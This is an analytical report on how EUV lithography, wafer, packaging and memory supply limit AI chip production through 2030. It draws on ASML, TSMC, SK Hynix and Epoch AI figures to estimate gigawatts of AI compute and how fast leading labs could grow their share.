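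### ASML's plans to 2028

ASML has raised its production targets repeatedly in 2026. In the spring, it planned to make at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and said it could make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 machines, planned to increase it by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

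Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). He said "we have to do more." Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

If the plans hold, ASML will make 110 machines a year by 2028, about two years earlier than Patel expected. The fleet would grow from 275 machines, the middle of his range, to 535 by the end of 2028. If ASML then made 110 a year, the fleet would reach 755 by the end of 2030. If it instead kept raising output by 30% a year, the fleet would reach about 860.

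The new machines are also faster. On the July call, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that the 30% increase in machines for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML is replacing its older model with faster ones (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The next model, the NXE:3800F, is rated at 260 wafers an hour.

Suppose the existing machines have an average rating of 160 wafers an hour and really manage 75. If new machines fall short of their ratings by the same proportion, the NXE:3800E would manage about 103 an hour and the NXE:3800F about 122. A fleet of 755 would then do the work of about 1,030 of Patel's machines:

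| Scenario | Machines at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, all for AI | Gigawatts a year, half for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| ASML's plans to 2028, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 215 | 108 |
| 30% more machines every year to 2030 | 860 | 245 | 123 |
| 110 machines a year from 2028, with newer ones running faster | 755 | 295 | 147 |

All four rows use Patel's 2 million passes per gigawatt. At 3.1 million passes, the last row falls from 295 to about 190 gigawatts, so extra exposures could cancel out the entire gain from faster machines.

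The table shows how fast the fleet could work once every machine is running, so it is a better guide to 2031 than to 2030. A machine that leaves ASML late in 2030 will produce no finished chips that year. Excluding machines shipped in 2030 leaves 645 of the 755, enough for about 185 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 at Patel's speed.

### Upgrades, phones and PCs

Foundries can also get more from the machines they already have. ASML (2026) said in a July video interview that many of its upgrades are now mostly software, so they raise productivity at once and take up little machine time. A 10% improvement across 275 machines would add as much capacity as 27 new ones, or about five months of ASML's 2026 output. Customers are buying these upgrades eagerly. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.8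 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third.

AI chips will not get all of the EUV machines' time, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need leading-edge chips too. If those products took up half of that time, Patel's 200 gigawatts would fall to 100, and Altman's 52 gigawatts would be about half of all AI chips made.

Rising memory prices may free some EUV machine time for AI by reducing phone sales. Patel expects annual smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 500 or 600 million in 2027. But he expects sales of cheap and mid-range phones to fall most. Many of these use chips from older nodes, so the drop would free less EUV time than an equal fall across all phones would.

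### Why ASML can't double its output at once

ASML already plans to raise output by about 70% in two years. Doubling output would mean making 130 machines a year. Every part of the supply chain would have to grow together, since a machine with a light source but no mirrors can't make chips.

Making the mirrors may be the hardest part to speed up. ZEISS's capacity limited ASML's output, according to ASML's 2025 annual report, as cited in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). Each machine has at least nine mirrors, not counting the mask, and Patel thinks the number is 18. ASML therefore needs roughly 600 to 1,200 nearly perfect mirrors for its 2026 output, and would need 1,000 to 2,000 for 110 machines.

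ZEISS began expanding its Oberkochen site in May 2022 and moved into the first new building, which is for offices, in July 2026. The whole project will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). Frank Rohmund, the head of ZEISS's semiconductor division, was nevertheless confident in August that the company could meet demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). ASML's warning came two months later, so Rohmund may have had a lower target in mind.

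Mirrors also differ between models. Dassen said ASML would more or less stop making its older, simpler model, the NXE:3600D, after 2026 because it will have used up the optics ZEISS made for it. ASML therefore can't fill a gap in supply by building more of that model.

ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and a site in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask. Each has its own specialised suppliers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at ZEISS work on EUV optics, and he doubts that new staff could learn the work quickly. His numbers are rough, but few people have experience of building these machines because the market is so small.

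ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and ships it on several planes. Engineers must rebuild and test it at the customer's site before it can be used in production. Patel says this takes many months. A sudden increase in output would therefore require more installation teams, and customers would need finished cleanrooms for the machines.

Floor space is less of a problem for now. Fouquet said ASML could achieve both planned increases by using its existing cleanrooms better. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. If the first building takes as long as the ZEISS expansion, it will open in the second half of 2030, too late to affect the number of AI chips made that year.

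ASML must also make more of its older immersion DUV machines, because most layers on a 3 nm wafer don't use EUV. It expected to ship about 130 of these machines in 2026, planned to ship 30% more in 2027 and was considering another 30% increase for 2028.

### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

EUV machines cost far less than the data centres that depend on them. Patel puts the price of 3.5 machines at $1.2 billion and the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion. At the $180 million price used earlier for a low-NA machine, the 3.5 machines would cost about $630 million. The same machines can make another gigawatt of chips every year for a decade or more.

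AI companies would gain far more from an extra EUV machine than ASML charges for it. ASML earns only its profit on the sale, and if demand collapses, it is left with idle factories and trained staff it doesn't need. Chip companies have been through many such collapses, which makes them wary of expanding as fast as their customers would like.

Patel argues that this caution builds up along the supply chain. AI developers ask for a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and each supplier below it trims the number again. If four companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer orders, the last one builds enough for about 66% of the original demand (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The shortfall also takes time to fix, because the last company may hear about higher demand months after the first.

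Van Gerven reported in April that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade. Doubling in a decade means growing only about 7% a year. An increase that is large for chip manufacturing can look small to an AI company whose needs double every year.

ASML is trying to act earlier this time. In April, Fouquet promised to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By July, ASML was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 before it had orders for all of them. An analyst quoted in Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026) welcomed the plans as a sign that lithography constraints were easing. But demand outgrew these plans, and by October ASML no longer expected to keep up.

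Higher prices would give ASML a stronger reason to expand. The company told investors in July that it had more room to raise prices, and *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that it plans to do so despite resistance from TSMC. Customers could also share the risk of expansion by paying deposits or ordering years ahead, as some are now offering to do. Neither higher prices nor customer commitments would produce many more machines before 2028, but both could affect how many ASML makes in 2029 and 2030.

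### Why a limit in gigawatts isn't a limit on computing

EUV machines limit how many wafers can be made. To express that limit in gigawatts, Patel had to assume how much power the chips from each wafer would use, and future chips will differ from Rubin.

If Nvidia halved Rubin's power use without changing its speed or size, a gigawatt would power twice as many chips. Making those chips would take twice as many wafers, and therefore seven machines instead of 3.5. The 700 machines could make only 100 gigawatts of chips a year, but those chips would perform as many operations as the original 200 gigawatts.

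If Nvidia doubled the chip's speed without changing its power use or the amount of silicon it needs, the limit would stay at 200 gigawatts, but the chips would do twice as much computing.

By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin data centre performs roughly 1.75 to 2.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as an H100 one. A gigawatt of Rubins therefore provides about as much 8-bit computing as 2.5 to 3.5 million H100s. Adding 200 gigawatts of Rubins a year would be equivalent to adding 500 to 700 million H100s, compared with the equivalent of 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Further design improvements would raise the total without requiring more EUV machines.

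A newer node doesn't necessarily yield more computing per EUV pass. If TSMC's A14, with its 38% higher density, needed 30 passes per wafer instead of the 20 at 3 nm, each pass would produce about 8% fewer transistors (1.38 / 1.5 = 0.92). Better designs or High-NA machines would have to offset that loss.

The choice of unit also changes comparisons between countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips are less efficient.

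### Yearly output and the installed total

Europe 2031 projects that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. The 370 gigawatts includes chips from earlier years, whereas Patel's 200 gigawatts is what the EUV machines could add in a single year.

The projection starts from a forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030, made in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Europe 2031 lowers that figure to account for expected shortages, mainly of EUV capacity, that would slow growth. In its projection, the installed total grows about 2.2-fold a year now but only 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

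If the total grows 1.25-fold to 373 gigawatts in the final year, about 75 gigawatts are added. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would take about 260 machines, or 37% of Patel's 700. Percentage growth can slow even when factories make as many chips as the year before. If they added 75 gigawatts every year, the total would grow 1.34-fold from 223 to 298 gigawatts, then 1.25-fold to 373.

To check its projection, Europe 2031 added up how many gigawatts of AI chips the EUV fleet could make from 2026 onwards. It got 780 to 870 if all of the fleet's capacity went to AI, and 390 to 430 if half did. The 50% share is an assumption. The calculation also builds on Patel's estimate, so it doesn't independently support his figures.

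The same calculation with ASML's newer plans gives about 700 gigawatts from 2026 to the end of 2030. This assumes Patel's speed and a steady output of 110 machines a year from 2028. If half of that capacity went to AI and no chips were retired, the installed total would reach about 380 gigawatts by the end of 2030, including the 30 that already existed.

However, AI may not use half of the machines' time from the start. If its share rose steadily from a quarter in 2026 to half in 2030, the total would reach about 310 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and pass 370 gigawatts around the middle of 2031.

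## Which part of chip production limits AI compute first?

In 2025, packaging and memory limited how many AI chips companies could make. Leading-edge wafers limited production less, because AI designers used only about an eighth of them and could outbid other customers for more. By late 2026, all three were in short supply, and memory was probably the tightest limit for at least some designers.

### Packaging, memory and wafers in 2025

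Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went to the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, in 2025:

| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% |
| CoWoS wafers | 580,000–625,000 | over 90% |
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |

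To estimate demand, Epoch AI divided each designer's revenue by average prices to get the number of chips, then added the chips and parts Nvidia and AMD had in stock. It multiplied the result by the parts in each chip, allowing for defects. To estimate supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price and scaled up the result to include other foundries. It based HBM supply on the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market, and CoWoS supply on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity. It accounted for the delay between making each part and shipping the finished chip.

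Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values. Demand exceeded supply, which would be impossible in reality, in almost none of the runs for CoWoS and in about 5% for HBM, so the margin for HBM is thin. The 12% figure for logic could also be somewhat wrong, but it would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

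TSMC built its CoWoS lines mainly for AI chips, so AI designers would use most of them even if there were plenty, and a share above 90% doesn't prove a shortage. The shares are more useful for working out where extra supply could come from. By outbidding every other customer, the four designers could have bought about eight times as many logic wafers (1 / 0.12 = 8.3), but at most 11% more packaging or HBM (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). Any further growth in packaging or HBM had to come from new production lines.

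However, phone and PC chips took up most of the other 88%, so the factories weren't idle. In October 2025, TSMC already described its AI capacity as tight in both wafers and packaging, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

### Why the move to 3 nm used up the slack

Most AI chips made in 2025, including Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2, used 5 nm-class processes. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm processes.

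Moving to 3 nm puts AI chips on a smaller node that other customers already wanted. The four designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers in 2025. That is 12% of the combined output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, but it would be about 31% of TSMC's 3 nm output of about 1.3 million wafers. If AI designers needed twice as many wafers a year later, all at 3 nm, they would use more than 60% of that output. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, also forecasts that the move to 3 nm will considerably raise AI's share of advanced logic.

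TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once production reaches the target size, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, but it is now building more 3 nm factories because demand has stayed strong. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that AI agents were also increasing demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), which use the same wafer supply as AI accelerators.

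TSMC's sales are shifting quickly toward 3 nm and 2 nm chips. Its 3 nm chips accounted for 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm revenue rose by 28%. 5 nm revenue hardly changed, and 2 nm revenue tripled from a low base.

Some of the extra 3 nm wafers come from converting 5 nm machines. This is faster than building a factory, but it leaves fewer wafers for chips that still use 5 nm, such as Blackwell.

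### The shortages of late 2026

TSMC and SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, both described severe shortages in their October earnings calls:

| Component | Position in late 2026 | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | short | two more factories in Taiwan, one in Arizona and one in Japan, opening in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2 nm wafers | short | annual capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging | short | new packaging plants in Taiwan and Arizona |
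| DRAM and HBM | SK Hynix "effectively sold out" to 2029 | much higher investment in 2027, including a first factory in Yongin |

In July an analyst asked Wei whether demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above supply, or more. He gave no number but called it "a very big gap". In October he said the gap was still large, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He added that it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Advanced capacity was still short on 23 November, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

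Packaging hasn't caught up with demand either. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that CoWoS packaging was still short and that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Less prominent shortages can also hold up production. TSMC mentioned shortages of chip-testing machines and of power management chips, which are made on much older nodes and used in large numbers in AI data centres.

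SK Hynix's customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The company expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030, a date also given by Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. It has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A good deal of the memory described as "sold out" was therefore still under negotiation.

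These companies benefit from making their products sound scarce, and customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage. For example, two cloud companies competing for the same AI developer might each order chips for it. Wei believes that customers are honest about their plans but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own, lower forecast and checks whether data centres are being built. It still found more demand than it could meet. SK Hynix takes deposits, which make inflated orders more expensive.

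The best evidence that memory is the tightest constraint is that some customers now want HBM stacks with eight memory dies instead of 12. The same number of dies then makes 50% more stacks, which SK Hynix says customers want so that they can build more accelerators. More stacks help only if these customers also have enough logic dies and packaging for the extra accelerators, so for them memory must be scarcer than either. The new stacks may hold only slightly less data. If each die holds 4 gigabytes instead of 3, a stack of eight holds 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for the old stack of 12.

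Profit margins also support this conclusion. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter, compared with 58.7% for TSMC. But margins are an imperfect guide to scarcity, because TSMC charges less than the shortage would allow. Wei doesn't want to squeeze customers out of the market.

### How long each part takes to expand

Companies can install chips in a finished data centre within weeks. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Everything further up the supply chain takes longer:

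| What a company wants to add | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A data centre | a few months in an existing building, about two years from bare ground |
| CoWoS packaging lines | about a year |
| A chip factory for an existing process | one and a half to five years |
| More EUV machines than ASML already plans to make | two years or more |
| A new process, with factories to run it | five to seven years |

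The packaging figure is an inference from how fast TSMC has expanded. Its CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to nearly 40,000 at the end of 2024 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC could hardly have grown that fast if each new line took several years.

Estimates of how long a factory takes to build vary because they count from different starting points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a survey of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years. TSMC's newest plan supports the shorter figure. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. But TSMC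 already has the process, trained staff and neighbouring factories, which a new entrant would lack.

A shortage of EUV machines could delay production even after a factory is built. In July TSMC expected no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. ASML, which makes the machines, expects shortages through 2028.

These differences explain why the limiting step changes. A packaging shortage may last only a year or two, because TSMC can add packaging lines quickly. Production then rises until something slower to expand limits it.

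A simple example shows the effect. Suppose there is enough packaging for 100 accelerators, enough memory for 120 and enough logic for 250, if AI designers outbid other customers. Packaging doubles each year, close to its growth in 2025. Memory grows by 60%, the rate at which SK Hynix once expected demand for HBM to grow. Logic grows by 25%, a rate that an analyst on TSMC's July call quoted for its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity from 2022 to 2027. (Wei said the current figure was higher.)

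| Year | Packaging | Memory | Logic | Accelerators built | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 250 | 100 | packaging |
| 1 | 200 | 192 | 313 | 192 | memory |
| 2 | 400 | 307 | 391 | 307 | memory |
| 3 | 800 | 492 | 488 | 488 | logic |
| 4 | 1,600 | 786 | 610 | 610 | logic |

Output nearly doubles in the first year but grows by only 25% in the fourth. A real foundry wouldn't keep doubling its packaging capacity while wafers were short. Wei said TSMC moves money towards whichever machines are the bottleneck, sometimes in its wafer factories and sometimes in packaging. This keeps capacity in the different parts of production more closely matched than in the example, and is one reason all of them were short at once in 2026.

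Memory makers are also cautious about building too much. SK Hynix is building the shells of new factories early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This shortens the wait for new capacity without committing the company to the full cost.

Electricity could stop AI companies from using the chips they buy, but so far it seems to have limited them less than chip supply has. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, according to Epoch AI, although connecting a new plant to the US grid has recently taken about five years and a new transmission line takes about ten. In January 2026 TSMC told investors that its wafer supply, not power, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC later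 sent teams to inspect power supplies and data centres in the United States and still found more demand than it could meet. SK Hynix expects the power that large cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while their investment grows by over 60%. Delays at individual sites could still leave some chips without electricity.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could be by 2030, measured in FLOP, the total number of operations in the run. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that this was feasible and that power would likely become the limit first, followed by chips.

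Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24).

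Epoch AI expected the United States to have about 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of that and could use 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, for one training run. That is only about 2 gigawatts more than the 6 required.

Chips left more room. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's central projection was that a lab could have about 100 million for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This assumed that:

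- production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM
- leading-edge wafer output would grow by 5% to 20% a year, with about 20% of the wafers going to data centre GPUs
- one lab would own 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training
- a run would last two to nine months

The results ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents. If all of TSMC's 5 nm and newer capacity went to GPUs, the total could be about ten times larger.

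Growth since then has been faster than Epoch AI assumed in several respects:

| | Forecast in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | 60% growth a year, or 2.6-fold in two years | nearly fivefold growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| New US data centre capacity | about 8 gigawatts a year | about 20 gigawatts expected in 2026 |
| Power capacity for AI | 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030 | about 30 gigawatts worldwide by the start of 2026 |
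| Limit reached first | power | packaging, memory and wafers |

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. If the total kept tripling every year, it would pass 100 million during 2027. Epoch AI had estimated that the world would need roughly that many by 2030 for one lab to have 20 million.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it kept quadrupling its computing power every year, it would have about 27 million by the end of 2027. If it used 80% of them for training, it could start a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2028. The 2030 forecast therefore looks cautious, provided that enough money and memory are available.

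Epoch AI's reasoning about wafers has held up less well. It calculated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, so it didn't expect wafers to be the main limit. But it said Nvidia might eventually outbid Apple and other customers for most of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, and something close to that now seems to be happening at 3 nm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly expects chip shortages to be significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, as long as investment continues. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the report has the same range as Epoch AI for the share of chips that one company can own, 10% to 40%.

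The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers it possible that a training run by 2030 could use 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is ten times Epoch AI's figure. The report expects enough power for runs of about 10 gigawatts, but on Epoch AI's assumptions a 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP run would need about 60 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt run could reach that total only if chips and number formats became about six times more efficient than Epoch AI assumed, or if the run lasted much longer.

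### Could a shortage of staff set the limit?

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt focused on the shortage of experienced engineers. Training them takes years, so money alone can't expand factory production quickly. They found that such shortages make it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034, though they still thought a large expansion was plausible.

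The ceiling of 10³⁶ FLOP is very high. An H100 performs about 3 × 10²² 16-bit operations in a year of continuous use, so reaching the ceiling would take 32 trillion H100-years. If the installed total started at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and tripled every year until the end of 2034, the chips could perform about 10³⁴ operations by then, or 1% of the ceiling. Even if the total quadrupled every year, they would reach only about an eighth of it.

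Tripling for that long is unrealistic because it would lead to about 390 billion H100-equivalents. At Rubin's efficiency, they would draw more than 100,000 gigawatts, at least 30 times the world's average electricity generation. Negele and colleagues' finding therefore counts against scenarios in which transformative AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, but it is little evidence about whether growth will slow before 2030. Staff shortages could still matter much sooner at particular companies, such as the makers of EUV mirrors.

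### How a lab can grow faster than the total

AI labs can get more compute before factories expand by taking a larger share of the chips already being made. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. The total was probably still below half with the AI labs at Google and Meta included, because both companies use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

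The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest, because the company disclosed that its data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The estimates for other companies are much less certain. For example, Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo.

A lab that grows faster than the total gains share in a predictable way:

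**share after *t* years = starting share × (lab's yearly growth / total yearly growth)^*t***

| | Starting share | Own growth a year | Total growth a year | Years until the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 10% | fourfold | 2.6-fold | 5.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 20% | fourfold | threefold | 5.6 |
| The five largest labs together | 45% | fourfold | threefold | 2.8 |

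The second row uses Epoch AI's example, and the 45% in the third is an assumption based on its estimate of "less than half". No lab will own every chip, so growth has to slow before that point. If one lab can get at most 40%, the lab in the first row reaches that share in a little over three years, or early 2029 if it starts from the end of 2025. After that it can grow only as fast as the total, so its yearly growth drops from fourfold to 2.6-fold. Several labs growing at once would reach their limits sooner, because they would be bidding for the same chips.

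Labs have several ways to take a larger share of the existing computing power. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That gave Anthropic more computing power without adding to the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks this kind of competition helped raise GPU rental prices by about 30%.

Total AI chip production can also grow faster than total wafer production for a while, by taking wafers from phones and PCs. Suppose AI designers double their wafer use every year while total 3 nm and 5 nm output grows by 25%. Their share of that output would rise from 12% in 2025 to 50% in about three years and 100% in about four and a half. After that, the number of AI chips could grow no faster than wafer output unless each wafer yielded more of them.

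Once both kinds of room are gone, fourfold growth would require chipmakers and data centre companies to expand far faster than they do now. Epoch AI estimates that, even as chips improve, investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion a year by 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. If investment levelled off, the stock of AI chips would still grow for years, but more slowly.
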